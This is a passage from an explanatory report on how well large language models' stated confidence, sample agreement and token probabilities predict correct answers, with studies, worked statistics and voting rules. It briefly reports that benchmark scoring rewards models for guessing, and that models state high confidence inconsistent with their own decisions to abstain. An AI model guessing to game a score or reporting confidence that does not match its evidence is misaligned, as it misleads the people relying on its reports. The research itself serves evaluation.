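In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a similar conflict between ECE and resolution in real data. They pre-registered the main study, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. For each question, they collected the model's stated confidence and measured agreement among ten sampled answers. They also trained a classifier (a *probe*) on the model's internal state as a third signal.

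All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right:

| Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten groups | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| Reliability | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 |

A firm that chose its confidence measure by expected calibration error (ECE) would pick stated confidence and get half the resolution. ECE also depended on the number of groups used to calculate it. The probe's ECE was 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten.

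Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question type before calculating ECE, so the low ECE for stated confidence does not mean that the models' raw statements were accurate. Recalibrating an uninformative signal moves every figure towards the average accuracy, which is why signal one has a perfect ECE. In nine of the ten combinations, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%.

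The audit also tested whether three ways of asking for confidence ranked answers in the same order. In the first format, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it chose whether to answer or pass, losing 2 points for a wrong answer. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They found 0.13 between the number and the labels, −0.07 between the number and the pass option, and 0.25 between the labels and the pass option.

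Part of the explanation is that the confidence scores barely varied. Of 15,000 scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little basis for ranking the answers. But in 27% of those cases, the model still passed when it had the option. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below 67%, so passing contradicts a reported confidence of 90 or higher.

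The audit is good evidence that the less informative of two signals can score better on ECE, but weak evidence that agreement beats stated confidence in current models. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and even its 7-billion-parameter version is far weaker than the models a hospital or bank would use in 2026. When Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions, stated confidence beat agreement.

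### How many answers to label

Suppose a firm labels 300 released answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of this size would contain no errors about one time in twenty, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. After *n* answers without an error, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials that record no cases of a side effect, if the sample is larger than 30. To support a claim of at most one error in a thousand, the firm needs about 3,000 answers without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

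The usual textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is unreliable when there are only a few errors. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several methods by simulation and found it among the least accurate for small samples with high accuracy. For the 70 answers that signal two would release, one of which is wrong, the Wald interval for the error rate runs from an impossible −1.4% to 4.2%. The Wilson interval, which Anglin found more accurate, behaves roughly as if the sample had two more right answers and two more wrong ones. It runs from 0.3% to 7.7%, so one error in 70 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about one in thirteen.

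These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Answers to ten questions about the same loan agreement are not, because a model that misreads one definition may get several of them wrong. Suppose 300 answers come from 30 agreements, ten from each, and the correlation between errors within an agreement is 0.2. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, giving the equivalent of about 107 independent answers. The upper bound on the error rate after a sample with no errors then rises from 1% to nearly 3%. Adding more agreements lowers this bound more than adding more questions about each agreement.

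Another reason ECE needs a large sample is that it ignores the direction of each gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so gaps caused by chance add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence in each of 30 answers, chance alone puts the observed accuracy about four points away from 90% on average. A small sample therefore makes well-calibrated confidence look miscalibrated.

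The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of answers. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only ten errors in 500 answers, so each error accounts for a tenth of the AUROC. If one of those wrong answers had the highest confidence in the sample instead of the lowest, AUROC would fall by 0.10. Meyer and colleagues had eight errors from one model and nine from the other, and they call their intervals descriptive for that reason. When they averaged DeepSeek's stated confidence with its agreement, AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating a model's confidence from outside, tests it on 1,953 examples, and reports a much narrower interval of 0.847 to 0.879.

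To collect 50 errors from a model that is right 98% of the time, the firm would have to label about 2,500 answers. It can label fewer by including more hard questions. It must then reweight the results to match the normal mix of questions before it reports accuracy or calibration, because both would otherwise look worse than in daily work.

A firm needs less data to compare two signals if it tests both on the same answers. It can draw thousands of samples from its labelled questions, with repeats allowed, and calculate the difference in AUROC for each. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this 2,000 times and discards any sample that contains only right or only wrong answers. The comparison should include only answers for which both signals produced a readable figure. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that unreadable replies are not random across models, so filling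 in missing figures would bias the comparison.

### When the answer key is wrong

When the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is marked as an error and looks exactly like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand after automatic marking. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one was on a disputed question, which they dropped. The check raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight.

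Errors in the answer key distort measured AUROC more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, and its confidence has a true AUROC of 0.90. Suppose also that the key is wrong for 30 of the questions the model got right, and that the model's confidence on those 30 is distributed as it is on its other correct answers. Then 50 answers are marked wrong, measured accuracy drops from 98% to 95%, and measured AUROC drops to 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66. A firm relying on that AUROC would probably reject a good signal.

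*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces bad labels to three main causes. The first is automatic rules that mark the form of an answer instead of its content. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 of their own marks and found five mistakes, all correct mathematics marked wrong because of formatting. The second is mistakes in older benchmarks that nobody corrected before reusing the questions. The third is questions with no single best answer. These are common in professional work, where two cardiologists may reasonably disagree about a treatment, or two lawyers about a clause.

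Checking only the answers marked wrong, as Meyer and colleagues did, can raise measured accuracy but never lower it. A firm should also check a random sample of the answers marked right, since some will match an error in the answer key. The checkers should not see the confidence figures, or they may look harder for mistakes in the low-confidence answers. If two experts disagree about the correct answer, the firm can put the question in a separate category and report how many such questions there are.

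### Results by subgroup

A good overall AUROC can come entirely from differences between types of question. Suppose a bank tests a model on 100 questions about interest rates, of which it gets 95 right, and 100 about covenants (the borrower's promises, such as keeping debt below a limit), of which it gets 50 right. The model states 90% confidence for every interest-rate question and 60% for every covenant question. AUROC is 0.78 over all 200 answers but only 0.5 within each type, so the stated confidence doesn't help a reviewer who works only on covenants tell right answers from wrong ones.

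The Qwen2.5 audit shows the same effect. Over the whole test set, raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with the probe's score (0.09). After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both signals within each combination of model and question type, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

The firm should report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately for each group in which it will use the model's reported confidence, such as each contract type or medical specialty. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, because with twenty groups one is likely to look unusually good or bad by chance. It also needs enough answers in each group. If 300 answers contain no errors and are spread evenly over ten contract types, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1% overall but about 10% for any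 single type.

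## What tests of recent models have found

Two studies from 2026 got very different results on how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In June, a researcher at Google DeepMind found it only a little better than guessing for several models. In a small September test on trivia questions, it was close to perfect for two other models. The studies used different questions, models and prompts, which probably explains much of the difference.

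### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave each model a question, recorded its answer, and asked in a separate call how likely that answer was to be correct. In a later call, the model was given the question and its answer again and had to either give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The confidence prompt did not mention this later choice. Kumaran could therefore compare each confidence figure with whether the answer was right and whether the model later chose to give it.

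The main experiments used four models that answered without reasoning first: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each, and science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with up to ten options. They got 54% to 65% of the SimpleQA questions right and 29% to 49% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

When models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, that number had an AUROC of about 0.51 to 0.68 for predicting whether the answer was correct. When they used ten verbal classes instead, the range was 0.53 to 0.65. Confidence calculated from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

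Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would commit. The results for two of the models on SimpleQA show the contrast:

| Model and score | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B, stated confidence (0–100) | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 235B, token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence (0–100) | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.84 |

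Across the eight combinations of model and test, the ten-class figure predicted commitment better than correctness by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in every combination except GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on SimpleQA.

The prompt for the final decision urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. When Kumaran removed that warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions, down from 72%. Stated confidence was still a better predictor of commitment than of correctness in nearly every combination.

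### Whether a threshold explains the gap

A simple threshold could produce the same gap between how well confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for predicting correctness might be only 0.65, depending on how well the model can judge its own answers. The gap could therefore appear even if stated confidence is only a poor estimate of correctness.

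Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, which leaves a *residual*. For example, if answers with a token-probability score of 0.7 have an average stated confidence of 80, an answer with the same score and a stated confidence of 95 has a residual of 15 points. Kumaran treats token probabilities as the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and predict nothing.

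The part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not account for predicted abstention. For the ten-class figure, this residual's AUROC for abstention was above 0.5 in all eight combinations, with a median of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

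This is good evidence that, in these four models, stated confidence adds almost no information about correctness beyond what token probabilities provide. It is weaker evidence for Kumaran's further claim that stated confidence reflects a separate readiness to commit. A model may misjudge an answer in the same way when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to commit. This mistake would also leave a residual that predicts abstention but not correctness. Under either explanation, the extra confidence is no reason to trust the answer.

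Kumaran also trained a classifier on Gemma 4's internal state just after the model had answered, before it saw the prompt that offered the choice. The classifier predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 3 Flash (a preview version), Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B, and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. He also added two harder tests, the hard tier of SuperGPQA (a set of graduate-level questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have no listed options. Stated confidence again predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, by a median of 0.16.

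However, token probabilities were no longer clearly better at predicting correctness. Kumaran could calculate them for two of the models, with these AUROCs for correctness:

| Model and test | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA (hard) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
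| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SuperGPQA (hard) | 0.64 | 0.56 |

A likely reason is that the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. The answer's token then has a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In a paper first released in August 2026, Bahuguna measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model but wrote out its working. Even when a run ended in a different answer from the model's most frequent one, the chosen letter was more than 22,000 times as probable as the next-best letter in at least three quarters of cases.

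For reasoning models, token probabilities are therefore a poor measure of the evidence, and the residual analysis is less convincing. Firms using these models also have less reason to pay for access to token probabilities. But stated confidence is not a strong alternative, since none of its AUROCs in the table is above 0.70.

### Better results on trivia questions

Meyer and colleagues got far higher figures in September 2026 with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 99 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-text answers. Each model gave a confidence figure in the same reply as its answer. The researchers also asked for P(True) in a follow-up call and drew three more answers to measure agreement. The AUROCs for correctness were:

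| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Stated P(True), in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The confidence stated with the answer was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Claude. DeepSeek's follow-up confidence figures were too low, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right. A firm that relied on those figures would send too many correct answers for review.

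The reworded requests that moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8 also changed how well the follow-up confidence figures ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. Asking for the chance that the answer was wrong lowered Claude's to 0.909. Because the models made so few errors, some of these changes may be due to chance.

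DeepSeek made nine errors and Claude eight, so one more very confident error could have lowered either model's AUROC by about 0.10. In another test, DeepSeek wrote 100 short claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 90%.

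### Why the two studies differ

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's AUROC is above the range that Kumaran found for non-reasoning models. DeepSeek would have had to make about four more errors, each with higher confidence than any right answer, for its AUROC to fall within that range.

The difference in questions probably matters more. Both models could answer most of the trivia questions, so their confidence only had to be lower on the few obscure ones to separate right answers from wrong. Kumaran's models had to choose among options that included a plausible wrong answer, and in 76% to 84% of their errors on SimpleQA, the non-reasoning models chose the wrong option most similar to the right one. Confidence is less likely to reveal an error when a model has confused two similar names than when it has no information about the subject.

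Multiple-choice tests also allow lucky guesses, which are rare when the model has to write the answer itself. Suppose a model reliably answers half the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It gets 62.5% right, close to GPT-4o's 64% on SimpleQA. Even if it reported 100% confidence in every reliable answer and 25% in every guess, its AUROC would be only 0.90, because its lucky guesses would have the same confidence as its errors. Lucky guesses lower AUROC too little to explain a value near 0.6, and token probabilities did better on the same questions.

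Some of the low figures come from the way the models used the scale. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 in 292 of its 296 readable replies, so its figures could barely rank its answers. The choice of scale also mattered. On SimpleQA, a model's 0–100 figures and its ten-class figures for the same answers had a rank correlation of only 0.36 to 0.51. The studies also asked for confidence in different ways. Kumaran used a separate call, while Meyer and colleagues asked for it with the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed that the way a prompt presents an answer can shift the figure considerably.

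Newer models may also be better at this, but the two studies share no models or question sets, so comparing them can't confirm it. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent reasoning model, reached only 0.64 on the four-option SimpleQA questions. That suggests the type of question matters at least as much as the age of the model.

Neither study measured within-question discrimination, so their AUROCs don't show whether stated confidence can choose among sampled answers.

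### Whether models act on their confidence

When a model commits to answers it is confident in, its confidence may cause the decision or only correlate with it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-option SimpleQA questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions without an option to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. When they added that option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about five percentage points.

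GPT-4o's token-probability confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used *activation steering* on Gemma 3 27B. They took the model's average internal state on high-confidence answers, subtracted its average state on low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

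The experiment shows that something in the model's internal state controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence answers partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference between the two groups may include a direct tendency to abstain. Kumaran's June study avoids this problem by steering Gemma 4 with a difference based on stated confidence, measured before the model had any option to abstain, and by removing the part that overlapped with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence still increased abstention.

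Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it exactly. The researchers estimated that when GPT-4o's token-probability confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and picked the one that worked best. A firm that tells a model to answer only if it is more than 80% sure therefore can't assume that the model will apply that threshold. It is safer to record the model's confidence and have software apply the threshold.

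Both papers used four-option SimpleQA questions and report 63.7% accuracy for GPT-4o, but the AUROC of its token probabilities for correctness is 0.90 in the causal study and 0.742 in the June study. The comparisons between signals within the June study are more reliable than either value, because they test the signals on the same answers.

### Why models answer when they are unsure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Training models to do well on these tests teaches them to guess. The paper proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored, instead of adding separate tests for false statements.

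Better scoring would not remove every error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues on statistical grounds that a model that predicts text well will generate some false statements even under ideal conditions.

The scoring argument explains why a model gives an answer, but not why it states a confidence of 95%. A test that counts only right answers ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess, state 10% and lose nothing. Kumaran suggests that training may reward a confident or cautious style regardless of whether the answer is correct, but he did not test this. Models also don't always guess, as GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions when the prompt allowed it to and urged caution.

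### Errors that recur in every sample

A model that guesses may give a different wrong answer each time, and sampling can reveal that. Other errors recur in every sample. In the trivia study, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight came up again in all three additional answers, so a reviewer who relied on agreement would have accepted all six.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

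As models make fewer errors, recurring errors can make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and 60 of them recur, while a larger model makes 120 errors and 60 of them also recur. The larger model is much more accurate, but an agreement check would miss half of its errors, compared with a fifth of the smaller model's.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error. They used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs:

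| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), original form | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement between samples fails almost by definition when the model repeats the same error in every sample. The wrong answer then has full agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, kept some of its value on these errors, which is a reason to ask the model about an answer even when every sample agrees. The researchers did not test confidence written as a percentage.

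A second model helps because different models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a recurring one. Tan and colleagues had access to the models' internal states, which commercial providers rarely offer. A firm could instead compare answers from two providers, but it would have to measure for itself how often their models share errors, since the models in the study date from 2024. The cause of recurring errors is uncertain, though Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

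Recurring errors may also explain why studies differ on how useful agreement between samples is. Agreement was more informative than stated confidence in the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues audited, but less informative in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A weak model makes many errors that vary between samples, which low agreement can reveal. If a stronger model's remaining errors mostly recur, agreement reveals fewer of them. The number of samples also differed. Ghosh and colleagues used ten, while the DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 results relied on three extra answers, which can produce only four different agreement scores.

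Bahuguna's results on graduate-level science questions don't fit this explanation, because his models were weak and agreement between samples was still a poor guide to which answers were right. Qwen2.5-7B's most frequent answer was right only 52.5% of the time on the questions where its samples agreed most. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna found no mechanism that explains this and describes it as an open problem.

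## Choosing or weighting the sampled answers

A firm that has sampled ten answers to a question needs a rule for turning them into one result. A majority vote does not use reported confidence, but other rules do, and two of those rules can give opposite results on the same answers.

### The rules

Most of the rules follow the same steps:

1. Put the runs that reached the same answer into one group.
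2. Give each run a weight.
3. Add up the weights in each group, and return the answer with the highest total.

They differ only in the weight. For a run with confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, the weights are:

| Rule | Weight of one run |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Summed confidence | *c* |
| Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC) | exp(*c*/*T*), divided by the total of exp(*c*/*T*) over all runs |
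| Log-odds | ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) |

Summed confidence is the weighted vote already used on Henry's cycling problem, and radiology researchers have tested a related rule called the Top Weighted Score. Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced CISC, which weights the runs with a *softmax*, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax has a setting *T*, also called a temperature, which is separate from the temperature that governs sampling. A very large *T* makes all the weights nearly equal, so CISC becomes a majority vote. As *T* approaches zero, the most confident run gets almost all the weight.

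Picking the single most confident answer needs no groups:

1. Find the run with the highest confidence.
2. Return its answer.

Filtering adds a step before the vote:

1. Rank the runs by a score.
2. Discard those with the lowest scores.
3. Hold a plain or weighted vote among the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm asks a model five times whether a supply contract lets the buyer terminate early. Three runs answer yes, each with a confidence of 0.60, and two answer no, each with a confidence of 0.95.

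| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | A |
| Single most confident answer | 0.60 | 0.95 | B |
| Summed confidence | 1.80 | 1.90 | B |
| CISC, *T* = 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| CISC, *T* = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |
| Log-odds | 1.22 | 5.89 | B |

CISC switches from A to B when *T* falls below about 0.86. B wins if 2 × exp(0.95/*T*) > 3 × exp(0.60/*T*), which simplifies to exp(0.35/*T*) > 1.5. Taking logarithms gives *T* < 0.35 / 0.405.

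The right *T* depends on the confidence scale. If the same model reports 60 and 95 instead of 0.60 and 0.95, the switch happens at a *T* of about 86. If a firm left *T* at 1, a run at 95 would get about 10¹⁵ times the weight of a run at 60, so CISC would simply return the answer with the highest reported confidence.

### Where log-odds weights come from

In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush proved that log-odds weights give the lowest possible chance of error under certain conditions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out these conditions. There must be two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each voter's chance of being right must be known. The voters must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

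The rule comes from comparing how probable the votes would be if each answer were correct. If B is correct, three runs at 0.60 were wrong and two runs at 0.95 were right, which has a probability of 0.40³ × 0.95². If A is correct, the probability is 0.60³ × 0.05². The first probability is 107 times the second, so B has a probability of about 99%. Taking the logarithm of this ratio turns the multiplication into a sum of log-odds.

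That 99% depends on the model's confidence figures being accurate. Suppose the firm checks past answers and finds that those marked 0.95 were right only 60% of the time, and those marked 0.60 were right 58% of the time. The corrected weights are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 for each B and ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323 for each A. A now wins by 0.97 to 0.81, but its probability of being correct is only about 54%, so a lawyer should read the clause.

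Log-odds weighting is the most sensitive of these rules to errors in stated confidences near 100%. A run with a stated confidence of exactly 100% gets an infinite weight and decides the result alone. Estimating accuracy from checked answers still leaves the weights uncertain. If 190 of 200 answers marked 0.95 were right, the 95% Wilson interval for their accuracy runs from 91% to 97%, and the corresponding weight from 2.3 to 3.6. Berend and Kontorovich also show that when the voters' accuracies have to be estimated, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

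Independence is harder to satisfy. The software draws each run separately, but all the runs come from one model reading one contract. If the model tends to misread a definition, both B runs may contain the same misreading, in which case the second adds little evidence. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme case of voters without independent information, where each voter is right with probability *p* and the majority is also right with probability *p*, however many people vote.

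*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to questions with *K* possible answers, still assuming independent voters. The weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*c* / (1 − *c*)). With four options, every run's weight rises by ln 3, or about 1.1, so the number of runs that give an answer matters more. Wrong runs can be spread over three answers, so agreement among several runs is stronger evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question.

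They also prove that a plain majority vote is the best possible rule if all voters are equally accurate, and they apply this result to repeated runs of one model. The proof assumes that the rule uses only the answers, so reported confidence can improve on a plain vote only if it helps to show which runs are more likely to be right on a given question.

### Within-question discrimination

Within-question discrimination measures whether confidence does this. For each question, pair every right answer with every wrong one:

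> within-question discrimination = pairs in which the right answer has the higher score / all such pairs

A value of 50% is no better than chance. The contract example has 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in all six if it is B, and in none if it is A. A question on which every run is right, or every run is wrong, has no pairs, so it doesn't count.

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing among sampled answers, because it may be the same for every answer to a question. A weighted vote then gives the same result as a plain count, and picking the most confident answer amounts to picking one at random.

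Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the pairs of right and wrong answers from all questions, which gives more weight to evenly split questions. With 30 runs per question, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers gives 225 pairs, while one with 29 right and one wrong gives 29. A firm can instead calculate the measure for each question and average the results, which gives equal weight to every question that has both right and wrong answers.

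### What CISC gained

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested CISC on nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, all from 2024 and with 2 to 123 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and a collection of reasoning puzzles. For each question they generated 30 answers and repeatedly drew sets of five or ten from them. They tuned *T* for each model and confidence method on a tenth of the data.

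The table shows the results with ten samples. The researchers calculated the calibration errors and Brier scores after rescaling the confidence figures to fit the data.

| Confidence method | Calibration error | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved | Relative accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
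| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True), from token probabilities | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

The model's stated confidence, on a 0–100 scale, had the best Brier score, but it was worse than both scores based on token probabilities at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Using it to choose or weight the answers also produced a smaller gain.

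The reduction in samples looks much larger than the accuracy gains because extra votes add little after the first few. With stated 0–100 confidence, a plain vote needed 14.4 samples on average to match CISC with ten, so CISC used about 30% fewer. But if a model is right 70% of the time with a plain vote, a relative gain of 0.4% raises its accuracy only to 70.3%, and a gain of 1.1% raises it to 70.8%. CISC is therefore mainly useful for drawing fewer samples, and does very little for a hospital that wants fewer wrong answers.

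Even the saving may disappear in professional use. The researchers ran the models themselves and could reuse the stored computation when they asked for confidence, so the extra step added little computation. A firm that uses a commercial interface may have to pay full price for a second call per sample, in which case 15 plain samples would cost less and do about as well.

Summing the stated 0–100 confidence scores from ten samples without a softmax gave the same 0.4% gain in accuracy, but saved 20% of the samples instead of 30%. A softmax with *T* left at 1 reduced accuracy by 1.4% with ten samples and by 2.6% with 30, for the reason shown in the contract example.

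Choosing the single most confident answer did much worse. With P(True) as the score, choosing it from ten samples reduced accuracy by 4.5% compared with a plain vote, and it was about as accurate as a vote over five samples. Going from five samples to ten made the loss larger, since each extra sample gives a wrong answer another chance to get a very high score. Because this rule selects the highest confidence score, the score reported with the chosen answer is also likely to be too high.

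Using P(True) only to break ties raised accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 1.1% for CISC. Tie-breaking changes the result only when the leading answers have equal votes, so it is a cautious choice for a firm that has not yet tested weighting on its own work.

To see what low confidence reflects, Taubenfeld and colleagues also had two doctoral students read 90 answers, without the confidence scores or the correct answers, and mark flaws in the reasoning. The students found flaws in 67% of the answers with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low-confidence answers often had unfinished calculations or a result that matched none of the options. Low confidence was not associated with reasoning that left the choice open between several plausible options, although a reviewer in law or medicine would probably want to know about such cases.

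### Filtering out weak runs

DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), filters runs using token probabilities instead of the model's own statements of confidence. It scores each token by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the top few candidates. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have almost none, so their negative logarithms are large and the score is high. A low score means that the probability was spread across several candidates.

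An average over the whole reasoning can hide a short passage where it went wrong. DeepConf therefore looks at part of the run, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the stretches with the lowest scores. The procedure is:

1. Generate the runs and record the token probabilities.
2. Score each run on the chosen part of its reasoning.
3. Keep the 10% of runs with the highest scores, or 90% in the cautious version.
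4. Hold a vote among them, weighted by the scores.

Fu and colleagues tested this mostly on questions from mathematics competitions, with 512 samples per question. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of their combinations. AIME and HMMT are American competitions, and GPQA Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna also used.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted by average score, no filter | Top 10% by final-stretch score |
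|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

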